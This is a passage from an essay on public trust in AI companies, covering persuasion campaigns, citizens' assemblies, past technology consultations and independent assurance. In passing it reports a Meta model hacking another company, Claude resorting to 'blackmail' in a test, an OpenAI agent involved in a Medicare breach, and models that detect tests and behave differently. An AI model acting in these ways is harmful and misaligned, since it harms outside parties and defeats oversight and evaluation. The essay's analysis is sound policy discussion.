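Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed at first to support the deficit model. In 2006 few Americans had heard much about it. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) found that 81% of people familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Many observers expected support to grow as more people learned about it.

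The researchers tested this on 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant the benefits outweighed the risks.

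The researchers had also sorted people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" favour free markets and accept differences of rank. "Egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility, and tend to be suspicious of industry.

| Group | Average rating without the paragraphs | Average rating with the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
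| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Balanced information had no overall effect because the two groups moved in opposite directions. People who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about guns, mad cow disease and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused that. People with certain values probably both worry less about such things and read more about new technology. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said earlier polls had been "confusing cause with effect".

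The shifts were small, about a twentieth of the scale's range, and the researchers used a lenient statistical test on fairly small groups. People's reactions to two paragraphs about an obscure technology may also be a poor guide to how they would react to months of argument about a famous one. But the result is a reason for AI companies to be cautious, especially in America, where Republicans and Democrats already increasingly differ in their confidence in those companies. A leaflet that gives equal space to benefits and risks could divide the country further without changing average opinion.

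Braman and colleagues hoped that researchers would find ways of framing information that let people with different values take in the same facts instead of dividing over them. A company could use that research to help people understand, or just to find out which story each group would believe.

### Why a distrusted company's word counts for little

The experimenters supplied the information themselves. People have another reason to discount information when it comes from a company they distrust.

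Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new system passed its safety tests, and the company then announces that it did. If people think the company would announce a pass 90% of the time even after a failure, the announcement raises the chance only to 53%. If they think it would do so 20% of the time, the announcement raises it to 83%. So announcements are least convincing when they come from distrusted companies, which most need to reassure the public.

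Judging by the numbers, a company could also make its claims more credible by publishing its failures, which would give people some reason to believe it when it later reports a success. These admissions might lower trust at the time, as they may in medicine, but without them the later good news would do little to persuade people.

### The campaigns of 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began a media campaign to promote its vision of AI in July 2026. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) quotes the video advertisement: "Call us optimists, call us dreamers". The narrator contrasts Meta with people who believe AI will leave everyone behind, and cites the company's 22 years of connecting people as support.

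On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, followed it with an essay of about 6,500 words, *The Future is for Everyone*. He found it "surprising" that AI developers talked so much about doom. He predicted that everyone would have a personal agent, a patient tutor and cheap tools for starting a business, and that employment would grow. He also argued that AI far beyond human ability would be safest if everybody had it. He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which would make the courts unfair if only one person had it, but fairer than they are now if everyone did.

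The lawyer example is a real argument, which readers can assess and reject. Two equally good lawyers balance each other, but it is less obvious that a defender can always stop an attacker who has the same tool. Other parts of the essay are more like promotion. PPC Land, a trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", which pays for Meta's AI. A reader deciding whether to give a personal agent her calendar, health records and shopping list would want to know how the company makes its money. The timing was also awkward. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

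Zuckerberg also said that Meta offers towns that host its data centres a "community compact", which promises well-paid jobs, investment in schools and public services, and steady energy prices. A new fund will support each community directly. His main example is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where teachers each received a $50,000 bonus because Meta's data centre had raised tax revenue. The bonuses are a substantial benefit, but by his own account they came out of taxes, so they are evidence that a data centre can help a town's budget and only weak evidence of Meta's generosity.

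Other technology companies facing local opposition have made similar offers, including job guarantees and investment in clean water, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* ("AI can't win people over"). Zuckerberg writes that towns where Meta invests for the long term are more supportive, but he gives no figures, and in November voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they had the chance.

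Such offers are not bribes if they compensate a town for real burdens, as Hansson's rule can require. They become suspect when the company makes them instead of answering residents' questions, for example by giving a school new computers when parents have asked how the generators will affect the air.

### "Fundamentally a crisis of trust"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a different view in a post on 15 August. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ordinary people, he wrote, have for decades suspected companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought a glossy marketing campaign would fail because most people now regard the promise that AI will cure cancer as deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote, and he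 conceded that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

He is probably right about marketing, as the invented numbers illustrate. Any company can promise a cure whether or not it has one, so the promise is weak evidence. A patient's recovery is stronger evidence because it is hard to fake.

A cure would give the public less reason to trust AI developers than Amodei seems to assume. It would show that a company is competent at biology, but not that it cares about the public's interests or that its next model is safe. A developer deciding whether to release a system this month also can't rely on benefits it hopes to deliver in five years. It might still let a few hundred cancer researchers use the system in the meantime, since they could produce those benefits without the general public having to trust anyone.

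His diagnosis also suits his company, because it places the cause of the distrust decades before Anthropic existed. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, puts much more of the blame on the industry's conduct, citing two decades of harmful social media, the use of writers' and artists' work without permission, and layoffs by companies that boast of replacing people. On this account, the companies are treating an accountability problem as a public relations problem. Branch's examples of the "rehabilitation campaign" include Meta's academy for training tradespeople, Anthropic's scheme to place young people in charities, and a partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft to train teachers. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, objects even to the word "trust", because it lets executives describe complaints about their conduct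 as a state of mind in the people complaining.

Branch is right that a training academy does not address a copyright complaint. But the charge groups together companies with different records, and Anthropic, for example, has never run a social network.

### Whether the warnings caused the distrust

Some people in the industry make the opposite complaint, that companies have frightened the public with their own warnings. According to The Rundown AI, one of the critics Amodei was answering had said that his talk of risk was helping campaigns against data centres. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) uses a comparison with airlines to suggest that talking about safety problems is bad marketing. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also objects on ethical grounds. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To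 Do About It*, he accuses leading companies of comparing AI to nuclear weapons to make their products seem powerful, and asks developers to be truthful about both benefits and harms.

The polls give this complaint little support. Concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, when executives' warnings became prominent, but that was also when millions of people first tried a chatbot. Most Americans do not know who Amodei is, so he can hardly be the main cause of their concern, though his warnings may have reached some of them through headlines that did not name him. His company has not obviously suffered for his warnings either, since it ranked far above OpenAI for reputation.

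Whether a warning is true matters more than whether it lowers trust. If the danger is real, people who hear about it and become more cautious are better informed, and a company that kept quiet would be seeking trust it did not deserve. If a company exaggerates the danger to impress investors, it misleads people just as an advertiser who exaggerates benefits does. Listeners have some reason to suspect companies of both keeping quiet and exaggerating. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that Amodei once predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and has since called it a multiplier of output. OpenAI's Sam Altman changed his message in a similar way, Ma adds, and both shifts came as the two companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Both men may simply have learned more. Amodei maintains that honesty about risks is right in itself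 and no worse for credibility than ignoring them.

### Whether a developer may cultivate support

Critics of persuasion think that a developer stops asking whether the public might be right when it fixes its release date and then hires people to overcome the opposition. In their view, it acts like a surgeon who responds to a patient's refusal of an operation by asking which argument would get her to sign. The developer treats the public's judgement as an obstacle and learns nothing from it.

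Persuasion can also make trust less accurate. In the discerning country of the earlier example, the public distrusts 24 untrustworthy developers and 14 trustworthy ones. Suppose every distrusted developer runs an advertising campaign, and half the campaigns succeed, whether or not the developer is trustworthy. Seven trustworthy developers and 12 untrustworthy ones gain the public's trust. The chance that a trusted developer is untrustworthy rises from 10% to 22%.

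Unfounded fear of a technology can lead to deaths. In the 1970s many British parents refused the whooping-cough vaccine because they feared brain damage, and large epidemics followed. A health service that had kept quiet out of respect for their judgement would have served those parents badly. AI may offer benefits of this kind. Ng also argues that distrust makes people slow to adopt useful tools, and notes that local protests in Indiana ended Google's plan for a data centre there. Opponents of a technology also campaign, sometimes with false claims, and it would be odd to forbid only the developer to reply.

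A developer may argue its case to the public, as a defendant may in court. But unlike public debate, a court gives the other side equal time and can order a defendant to hand over documents. Meta's advertising business takes in more than $59 billion a quarter, and no campaign group can match that revenue or see the company's internal tests. A developer therefore has a duty to disclose what only it knows, which its critics mostly do not have.

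The risk of misplaced trust also depends on the kind of campaign. A film of a happy family works equally well for a careful company and a careless one, but publishing every safety test, including the failures, works much better for the careful one, so it would help people tell the two apart.

### A test for campaigns

A developer can tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation in its own publicity by asking whether the campaign would still work if the audience knew everything the developer knows. A campaign that works only because people lack some of that knowledge is manipulation, even if every sentence in it is true.

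The medical chatbot's published error rate passes the test if the company isn't withholding worse figures. Meta's teacher bonuses pass if residents would still want the data centre after seeing the company's own forecasts of noise, water use and electricity prices. A company that tells conservatives its model will keep America ahead of China, and tells liberals that it will help nurses, passes only if each group would still be persuaded after hearing what the other was told. Warnings have to pass the same test. Ng complains that journalists described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to "blackmail" without making clear how hard the researchers had worked to corner it. If people stop being alarmed once they learn about the set-up, the warning fails just as an empty reassurance would.

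"Everything the developer knows" includes why it chose a catchy tune for its film, so the film doesn't pass the test just because the tune works on people who know all about the product. The film fails if viewers would feel cheated on reading a memo that explained how it would distract them from the error rate.

A bigger loophole is that a company's campaign can easily pass the test through ignorance. If the company never checked its chatbot's answers about children's illnesses, for example, it has no bad results to hide. The test is therefore fair only if the company has looked for the facts that worry its critics, and a company that hasn't looked should say so in its campaign.

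A campaign can fail even when the company is honest. Fully informed people may still say no because they don't want a machine to give medical advice, however accurate it is. The company then faces a disagreement about values, which more publicity is unlikely to resolve.

A developer could also run the test as an experiment, like the one on nanotechnology. Suppose 40% of people support a release before any publicity. The company shows one group its advertisement, and another group the advertisement with its internal safety results. If support rises to 55% in the first group and 53% in the second, the campaign's success depends very little on people not knowing the results. If support in the second group instead falls to 38%, the company has learned that its case for release would not persuade people who had seen the results, and it should reconsider the release before buying airtime.

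## Public engagement that can change the decision

Public engagement ranges from an evening meeting to an assembly that sits for months. It goes beyond persuasion only if participants' answers can change the release. Governments have run hundreds of public engagement exercises, some of which influenced later decisions, while others mainly gave officials something to cite.

### Three reasons to involve the public

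Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, set out three reasons in 1990 that writers on the subject still use. Kiss (2014), in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*, restates them:

- **It is right.** Leaving decisions about risk to experts is incompatible with democratic ideals (the normative reason).
- **It improves decisions.** Lay people's judgements about risk can be as sound as those of experts, and sometimes sounder, because experts have blind spots (the substantive reason).
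- **It wins acceptance.** People are more likely to regard a decision as legitimate if the public took part in it (the instrumental reason).

A company could consult the public because people have a right to a say, because their views may improve the decision, or because it wants them to accept its plans. It could have all three reasons at once, and it need not choose between them while the public approves. When the public says no, the three reasons lead to different responses. If people have a right to a say, their refusal counts even when it is inconvenient. If they are consulted to improve the decision, it counts as far as their reasons are good. If the company only wanted acceptance, a refusal just means that the consultation failed. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, describes this third approach as taking a particular outcome for granted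 and looking for the means to reach it. Campaigners can do the same when they use a consultation only to amplify their opposition.

Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* cites a review of American programmes from the 1960s and 1970s, which found that agencies often used participation to pursue their own ends without giving up any power. Using many methods did not guarantee broad participation either. North Carolina used 17, from slide shows to "goal-setting workshops", to involve the public in water planning, but more than half of those who took part represented an organised interest group.

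### Opening up and closing down

Stirling adds a contrast between engagement that "opens up" a choice and engagement that "closes down" discussion of it. He thinks of technology as a path that keeps branching. Once a society is some way down one branch, turning back becomes hard, as it did with the QWERTY keyboard. Engagement closes down a choice if the organisers take one branch as given and ask participants to judge it. It opens up the choice if they set out several branches, with the values and assumptions that would favour each.

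In Stirling's example of seeds, officials could ask the public whether to approve a genetically modified variety, or they could ask how to improve crops. The second question would also let people consider conventional breeding guided by genetic markers, or breeding programmes run with poor farmers. Stirling argues that large companies neglect some of these alternatives because they are harder to patent and profit from, not because they work less well. Similarly, an AI company could ask whether people approve of its medical chatbot, or it could ask them to compare a general release, a release to clinics only, a version that stores no conversations, and no release at all.

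Stirling thinks public involvement matters more as knowledge gets worse. Where experts know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, they can calculate a risk, though somebody still has to decide how to weigh an injury against an illness, or harm to a child against harm to an adult. Often experts can't give firm probabilities, or people disagree about what would count as harm, or nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. He points out that the early warnings about ozone damage and about the group of diseases that includes mad cow disease came from outside formal risk assessment. He chose these cases because the warnings were right, so we can't tell from them how many outside warnings were wrong. But they do support asking a wider range of people what could go wrong before calculating how likely it is.

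After the options are mapped, a company could still pick the one it preferred all along. Stirling accepts that someone has to choose, but he claims the choice will be more honest because the decision-maker can no longer pretend that the science supports only one option.

### How a consensus conference works

The best-known method of engagement on technology comes from the Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament set up in 1986. In a consensus conference, a small panel of lay people questions experts in public and writes a joint report. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, describes most of the procedure:

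1. **Preparation.** The organisers appoint six to eight specialists to a planning committee, which has to keep the range of expertise balanced. Members of parliament may have requested the conference several months before a debate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*.
2. **Selection.** The organisers recruit 14 to 16 citizens with a mixture of backgrounds.
3. **Evidence.** The citizens read an introduction, often by a science journalist, which the planning committee has approved. They draft their own questions and choose experts from the committee's list. Perko (2025) gives the preparation time as two weekends.
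4. **Deliberation.** The conference itself usually lasts four days. On the opening day the experts answer the panel's questions, and on the next the panel and the audience question them further. The citizens then withdraw to write their report.
5. **Recommendation.** On the last morning they read it to the experts, the audience and the press, as Participedia describes.
6. **Reply.** The report goes to interested organisations and to parliament, which is free to ignore it.

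The citizens are meant to reach agreement through discussion, not bargaining or a majority vote. That gives a lone doubter some influence, but it can also produce a bland report. Stirling warns that an exercise that presses for consensus can shut down political disagreement as effectively as a narrow risk assessment can.

Experts at a public conference do not have to agree with each other. In May 2003, Blok observed a conference on whether economists should put a monetary value on the environment. Rival experts challenged the economists' assumptions in front of the citizen panel, and the economists, who in Blok's view failed to reflect on their own values, did not defend themselves very successfully. He suggests that such events are also "expert dissent conferences". An AI company's safety team would face a harder test at one than in its own briefing, provided that somebody else chose the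 experts. But Blok had no access to the citizens' private discussions, so he had to infer from their report which experts had persuaded them.

The effect of consensus conferences on Danish law is disputed. Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* reports that one panel strongly opposed blood tests for job applicants and that in 1992, partly as a result, Denmark banned employers from requiring them. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* says the conferences had "unequivocal effects" on policy and that parliament wrote several panels' recommendations into legislation. But Heierbacher also describes a survey in which three-quarters of Danish members of parliament knew of the conferences, and only 13% of those thought they sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives. Both accounts could be true if a few conferences mattered a lot and most did not. Timing was part of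 the problem, because some reports arrived years before parliament considered the issue and others a few months after it had decided.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is usually larger and lasts longer. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* draws on close to 300 assemblies, juries and similar bodies to recommend how to run one. The public authority first sets a clear question and publicly commits to responding. The organisers then select members by lottery. They typically send invitations at random, then draw lots among those who accept to form a group that matches the population in traits such as age and sex. They should pay members and cover childcare, or people with little money or time will drop out.

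Assembly members hear a wide range of evidence and can ask for more. Trained facilitators make sure everyone gets to speak. The OECD recommends at least four full days of meetings in person and a coordinating team at arm's length from the authority. The authority should reply promptly to the assembly's recommendations and report on what it has done about them.

Larger panels give more reliable results. Suppose 60% of people would oppose a release if they had studied it. A random panel of 15 would have a 21% chance of containing a majority in favour, compared with about 2% for an assembly of 99. Small panels are also more likely to miss minorities. If 2% of the population is blind, a panel of 15 has a 74% chance of including no blind person, and an assembly of 99 still has a 14% chance. An organiser who wants to know how a product affects blind people should therefore invite some of them to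 give evidence. These figures assume a perfectly random sample, but people who accept an invitation probably have more interest in politics and more free time than those who decline.

Assemblies take months to organise and run. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, allows at least two months to secure official commitment and design the assembly, and up to two more for the lottery. Deliberation may then be spread over several months. A developer that starts this process when its model is finished would have to hold the model back for perhaps half a year. It would do better to start during training, when changing the model is also cheaper.

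An assembly can have great influence without making the final decision. In Ireland, as *Catching the deliberative wave* recounts, citizens deliberated on same-sex marriage and abortion before referendums on both, so the whole electorate decided. Most participants in British exercises don't seem to want the final decision to be theirs. Burall and Shahrokh (2010), in *What the public say*, reviewed evaluations of government-sponsored dialogues on subjects such as nuclear power and stem cells. They found that people wanted ministers to take responsibility for complex technical decisions, but also to explain afterwards what they had done with the public's views. People thought the money well spent only if the government listened. The review is useful but not neutral, since its publisher, Involve, promotes public engagement, and people who dislike such events are unlikely to attend them.

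### Why engagement meant to restore trust can defeat itself

When British institutions turned to dialogue, they largely hoped that it would restore trust. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, argues roughly as follows that it would fail:

1. Institutions treat distrust as a fault in the public, which dialogue will repair.
2. They therefore decide in advance what the dialogue is about, usually the risks of a technology, and leave out their own conduct and purposes.
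3. But their conduct and purposes are much of what people distrust.
4. People notice that nobody is addressing their concerns, and their distrust deepens.

Wynne's evidence for the opening steps comes partly from official documents. In 2004 the British government promised to hold public debates early in a technology's development, because otherwise technologies might be "held back by public scepticism". It would invite people to discuss the ethical, health, safety and environmental effects. Wynne points out that this list leaves out who wanted the technology, who would profit from it and whether the money would be better spent on something else.

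Wynne also thinks that officials abandoned the deficit model only in name. When they stopped saying that people didn't understand the science, they said that people didn't understand how science works, or that people wanted a life without risk. Robert May, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, complained in 2000 of a mistaken expectation that life could be "risk-free". According to Wynne, fieldwork shows nearly the opposite. People generally assume that experts can't foresee everything, and they become suspicious when officials talk as if they could. They want officials to admit that surprises are possible, plan for them, and answer for the purposes behind the project. They don't usually conclude that the technology must stop.

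An AI company could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should discuss elections, but they are worried that the company is racing its competitors and has broken earlier promises. They will think the company avoided their concerns, however well it runs the exercise.

Wynne also argues that an institution can control only its own trustworthiness. Trying to produce trust means trying to control how other people respond, which he considers contradictory in a relationship of trust. This seems too strong if it means that nobody can deliberately earn trust. A new doctor may listen to her patients partly because she wants them to trust her, and succeed. Wynne partly concedes the point when he says that the real problem is imposing an aim on others while believing that one is listening to them, rather than having the aim.

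The final step, that distrust deepens, has the least support. Wynne gives plausible reasons to expect it, but he doesn't compare people's trust before and after a dialogue, or compare a dialogue that examined an institution's conduct with one that didn't. Some disappointed participants may be no more distrustful than when they arrived.

### Judging engagement by its effect

Engagement may be worth doing even if it can't be relied on to raise trust. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014), in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, largely accept Wynne's criticism, but they argue that the legitimacy of an exercise depends on its outputs as well as who took part, and especially on its effect on how a technology is governed. A good exercise may even raise new doubts about the institution that paid for it. On this view, a company that cancels a dangerous feature after hearing from the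 public has used engagement well even if its poll ratings fall.

The effect of public engagement is best judged by whether a different answer from the public would have led to a different decision. Visible changes are a poor measure, because a panel that approved a release may have had the power to stop it, while a company may change only something minor, such as the colour of a warning label. Outsiders can check whether the public's answer mattered if the company states beforehand which decisions are open and what it would do in response to each likely answer. For example, it might announce that if most of an assembly opposes letting children use a product, it will release the product to adults only.

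Such a commitment would also answer part of Wynne's objection, because the company would have to say which of its plans it refuses to discuss. If the release date, the price and the business model were off limits, people would at least know that before giving up their time to take part.

An engagement exercise can influence a decision and still be bad if its participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Gregory (2016), in *Problem/science/society*, collects criticisms that organisers can use engagement to make a technology look legitimate and its opponents look unreasonable, and that they may prefer quiet citizens without settled views to activists. Organisers have good reason not to let activists fill the seats, since activists don't represent everyone else. But activists often know the subject best, so a fair organiser would let them give evidence and help frame the question.

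Public engagement has a mixed record of changing decisions. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) find that participation has had some successes but has often struggled to make science and technology more responsive or fair. Stilgoe and colleagues note that most innovation happens in private companies, whereas most engagement has concerned universities and public bodies. A ministry that ignores a public panel may have to explain why in parliament, while a company usually answers only to its shareholders and customers.

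### Three consultations

Three national consultations show how much depends on the design and on what the government had already decided.

| | GM crops, Britain, 2003 | Animal-to-human transplants, Canada, 2001 | Mitochondrial donation, Britain, 2012–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main methods | Open meetings and questionnaires, with ten small recruited groups | Six citizen panels, with surveys | Workshops, a survey and an open questionnaire |
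| Numbers | About 675 meetings, 37,000 questionnaires and 77 people in the groups | 107 panellists | 30 people in workshops, 979 surveyed and 1,836 questionnaire responses |
| Answer | Mostly hostile | Not yet | Favourable in the workshops and survey, mostly opposed in the questionnaire |
| Could the answer be no? | Only in part | Yes, as advice | Yes at the start and in Parliament, but not in a government consultation in between |

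The British government paid for the *GM Nation?* debate, and an independent steering board ran it. In June and July 2003, anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. More than half of those who returned the questionnaire said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 93% thought GM technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest.

Critics objected that the participants had chosen themselves, which can seriously skew the results. If 40% of a population opposes a technology, and opponents are ten times as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire, opponents will make up 87% of the responses. Independent evaluators found the general public less hostile and more ambivalent than the participants. The steering board had foreseen this problem and recruited the 77 people in the small groups from those who were not already involved. They began less hostile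 than the people at the open meetings, but their doubts grew as they learned more. The questionnaires therefore exaggerated the scale of the opposition, but the small groups' results suggest that it did not depend on ignorance.

Britain could not permanently ban every GM crop by itself, because the European Union decided on GM crops jointly, although the EU's pause on new approvals was still in place. The government had promised only to respond to the public debate. In March 2004 it rejected a general ban, approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that had done more harm to wildlife in farm trials. The maize's developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. The farm trials explain the decisions on individual crops better than the debate does. Many participants had suspected throughout the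 debate that ministers had already made up their minds, and a decision in line with the trial results was unlikely to convince them otherwise.

Canada began with a more open question by asking the public whether to transplant pig organs into people at all. Surgeons hoped these organs might make up for the shortage of human ones, but a pig virus could infect a patient and then spread to people who had never agreed to the operation. Health Canada, the government department responsible, paid the Canadian Public Health Association to run the consultation. The association convened six jury-style panels in different parts of the country, which questioned experts before reaching a view. Most panellists opposed going ahead, and the association advised Canada not to proceed with transplants into humans for the time being, because too many questions remained unresolved.

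A telephone survey for the same consultation found Canadians more favourable to the transplants than the panels were, so supporters and opponents each had a result to cite. The survey is the better guide to what the public thought at the time, while the panels better show what people think after hearing about the viruses. No human trials followed in the next few years. The advice probably made a trial harder to approve, but the science was also far from ready, so the panels may have prevented little.

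In 2012 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment in Britain, asked the public whether the law should allow mitochondrial donation. A woman with faulty mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, can pass a severe disease to her children. Doctors can prevent this by using healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg, which gives the child a small amount of the donor's DNA. People in the authority's workshops and representative survey were broadly in favour, given strict regulation, but most of those who answered its open questionnaire were against. The authority did not treat the questionnaire as a vote, and it advised ministers that there was general support.

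That was reasonable, since organised opponents had a strong incentive to respond, as with GM crops. But a regulator that can choose among several results needs to say beforehand how it will weigh them. Otherwise it can pick the one it likes. When ministers consulted again in 2014, they had already decided to legislate and asked only about the details of the regulations. Parliament still had to vote, so it could have rejected them. The Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, and the Lords then approved them too. Ten years later, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born using the technique.

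None of these consultations was designed to measure trust before and after, so their effects on it are uncertain. The Canadian organisers gave people the clearest chance to refuse, and the British fertility regulator asked its question early enough for the answer to matter. *GM Nation?* involved by far the most people, but that did not make up for the narrow range of decisions their answers could affect.

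### Public input on AI

AI companies have begun to hold their own public engagement exercises. Meta's Community Forums, an early example, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to discuss chatbots. Participants learned about the subject, talked in small groups and answered questions before and afterwards. The 2023 participants were asked how chatbots should behave, including whether a bot may imitate a human, but not whether Meta should release one.

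In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the popular ones into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. The model was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in tests. Participants had more direct influence than most consultations allow, because their proposals were used to train the model. But the model was experimental, and they had no say over which models Anthropic sold.

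In 2025 OpenAI did something similar with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, then compared their preferences with the rules. The preferences mostly matched the rules. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. People therefore had some influence on how existing products behave, but OpenAI made all the final decisions. In the same year Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which had worked on Meta's forums, announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Involving several companies makes it harder for any one of them to shape the question, but the public again had only an advisory role.

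None of these exercises could have stopped a release. The closest the public came to refusing in 2026 was in November, when some American towns voted on data centres, but those votes governed the buildings rather than the models. The companies' exercises may well improve their products and win some acceptance, which are two of Fiorino's reasons for involving the public. They do little for his democratic reason, because the companies chose the questions and could reject the answers. Wynne's objection also applies, since a person who thinks OpenAI is moving too fast could tell it how to answer a question about abortion but had no way to tell it to slow down.

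A company could let the public influence a release without giving it a veto over everything. Before training ends, the company could pay an independent body to convene an assembly of about 100 people, who would hear evidence from critics and the company's own staff. It could ask them to compare several forms of release with a delay, and promise in advance to wait six months if two-thirds preferred the delay. But 100 Americans can't speak for users in Lagos or Delhi, and a rival might release a similar system during the six months, which would reduce what the delay achieved. Those are reasons to limit the promise to decisions the company controls, such as who gets access and on what terms. If the company isn't willing to let the assembly's answer affect even those decisions, it should describe the exercise as market research.

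## Independent checks as a way to earn trust

A citizens' assembly can recommend how a company should release a medical chatbot, but it lacks the technical skill and access to find out whether the company has hidden a dangerous fault. Assurance means having an independent body check for such faults. If deployment depends on the result, people who distrust the developer no longer have to take its word. They have to trust the checker instead, which deserves that trust only if it is competent, independent and able to stop a release.

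### Why the public can't do the checking

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most of the public are subject to AI without choosing it, so their trust doesn't fit the common picture of a user deciding whether to rely on a particular system. A bank may use software to score loan applications, and an employer may use it to sort CVs, without the applicants finding out. Knowles and Richards argue that because such people can't refuse the technology, their distrust puts no pressure on companies to behave better.

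*Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) makes the more usual assumption that distrust slows the spread of AI. Each view fits some products, since distrust can drive users away from a chatbot but not from the software that screens benefit claims.

People lack the expertise, access and time to check every AI system that affects them. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", their term for the whole system of rules for AI and the people who enforce them. Similarly, hospital patients rarely look into a surgeon's training, because they rely on medical schools, licensing boards and courts to keep incompetent surgeons away from them.

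Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain what such a system needs. People must be able to read its signs, as patients take a white coat to mean a doctor, so AI would need an agreed meaning for claims such as "fair". Someone must visibly punish companies that break the rules, or people will stop believing in the rules. Auditors also need the power to obtain evidence and act on it. In practice, developers would record in a standard form how they built and tested each system, and expert auditors would use these records to weed out the harmful ones. Their decisions would then serve as precedents, as in case law. (Richards works for IBM and helped to develop one such form.)

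More surprisingly, they advise against explaining to the public how AI systems work, because such explanations might suggest that individuals have to judge the systems for themselves, which is the auditors' job. This advice seems wrong for people who want to challenge a decision. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites research showing that some explanations help people do this without knowing any data science. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £2,000 more.

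Knowles and Richards offer a theory without new data, so they don't show that people distrust AI because they have noticed a lack of enforcement. They also claim that "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy". O'Neill's example of con artists, who seek trust without becoming trustworthy, contradicts this, but the claim is more plausible where auditors are good enough to catch them.

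### The comparison with aircraft

Most airline passengers fly without knowing who built their plane's engines. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the United States regulate the most capable AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

| | Airliners in the United States | The most capable AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
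| What the maker must show before release | Among much else, that the structure can bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and that everyone can get out in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked | Some laws require developers to publish safety plans and test results, but set no pass mark |
| Who approves the release | The FAA | The developer |
| Who can stop use afterwards | The FAA, or another country's regulator in its own airspace | The developer; in the European Union, the European Commission can also require it to withdraw a model |
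| Who investigates accidents | The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA | Usually the developer |

The lack of a pass mark may be the hardest gap to close. Engineers can calculate the load a wing must bear and bend one until it breaks, but nobody has a comparable figure for how well a model must resist a user who wants to make a biological weapon. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. And people use a single model for tasks its developer never imagined.

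Stopping an AI model can be easier than grounding a plane. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once. But if the developer has let people download it, they can keep using their copies whatever a regulator says.

The National Transportation Safety Board examines flight recorders, publishes the probable cause of an accident and can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. Courts can't use its reports in lawsuits for damages, which probably makes witnesses more candid. AI has no real counterpart to the board. After the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI's own staff worked out what its agent had done.

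Aircraft certification can fail too. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, the second in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. The FAA had relied too heavily on the company it was supposed to check. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about software involved in both crashes. But the FAA kept the plane out of service for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Passengers probably trust flying more because of decades of such corrections, and the safety record they produced, than because of any certificate, and a new AI regulator would start without that record.

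### The European AI Act

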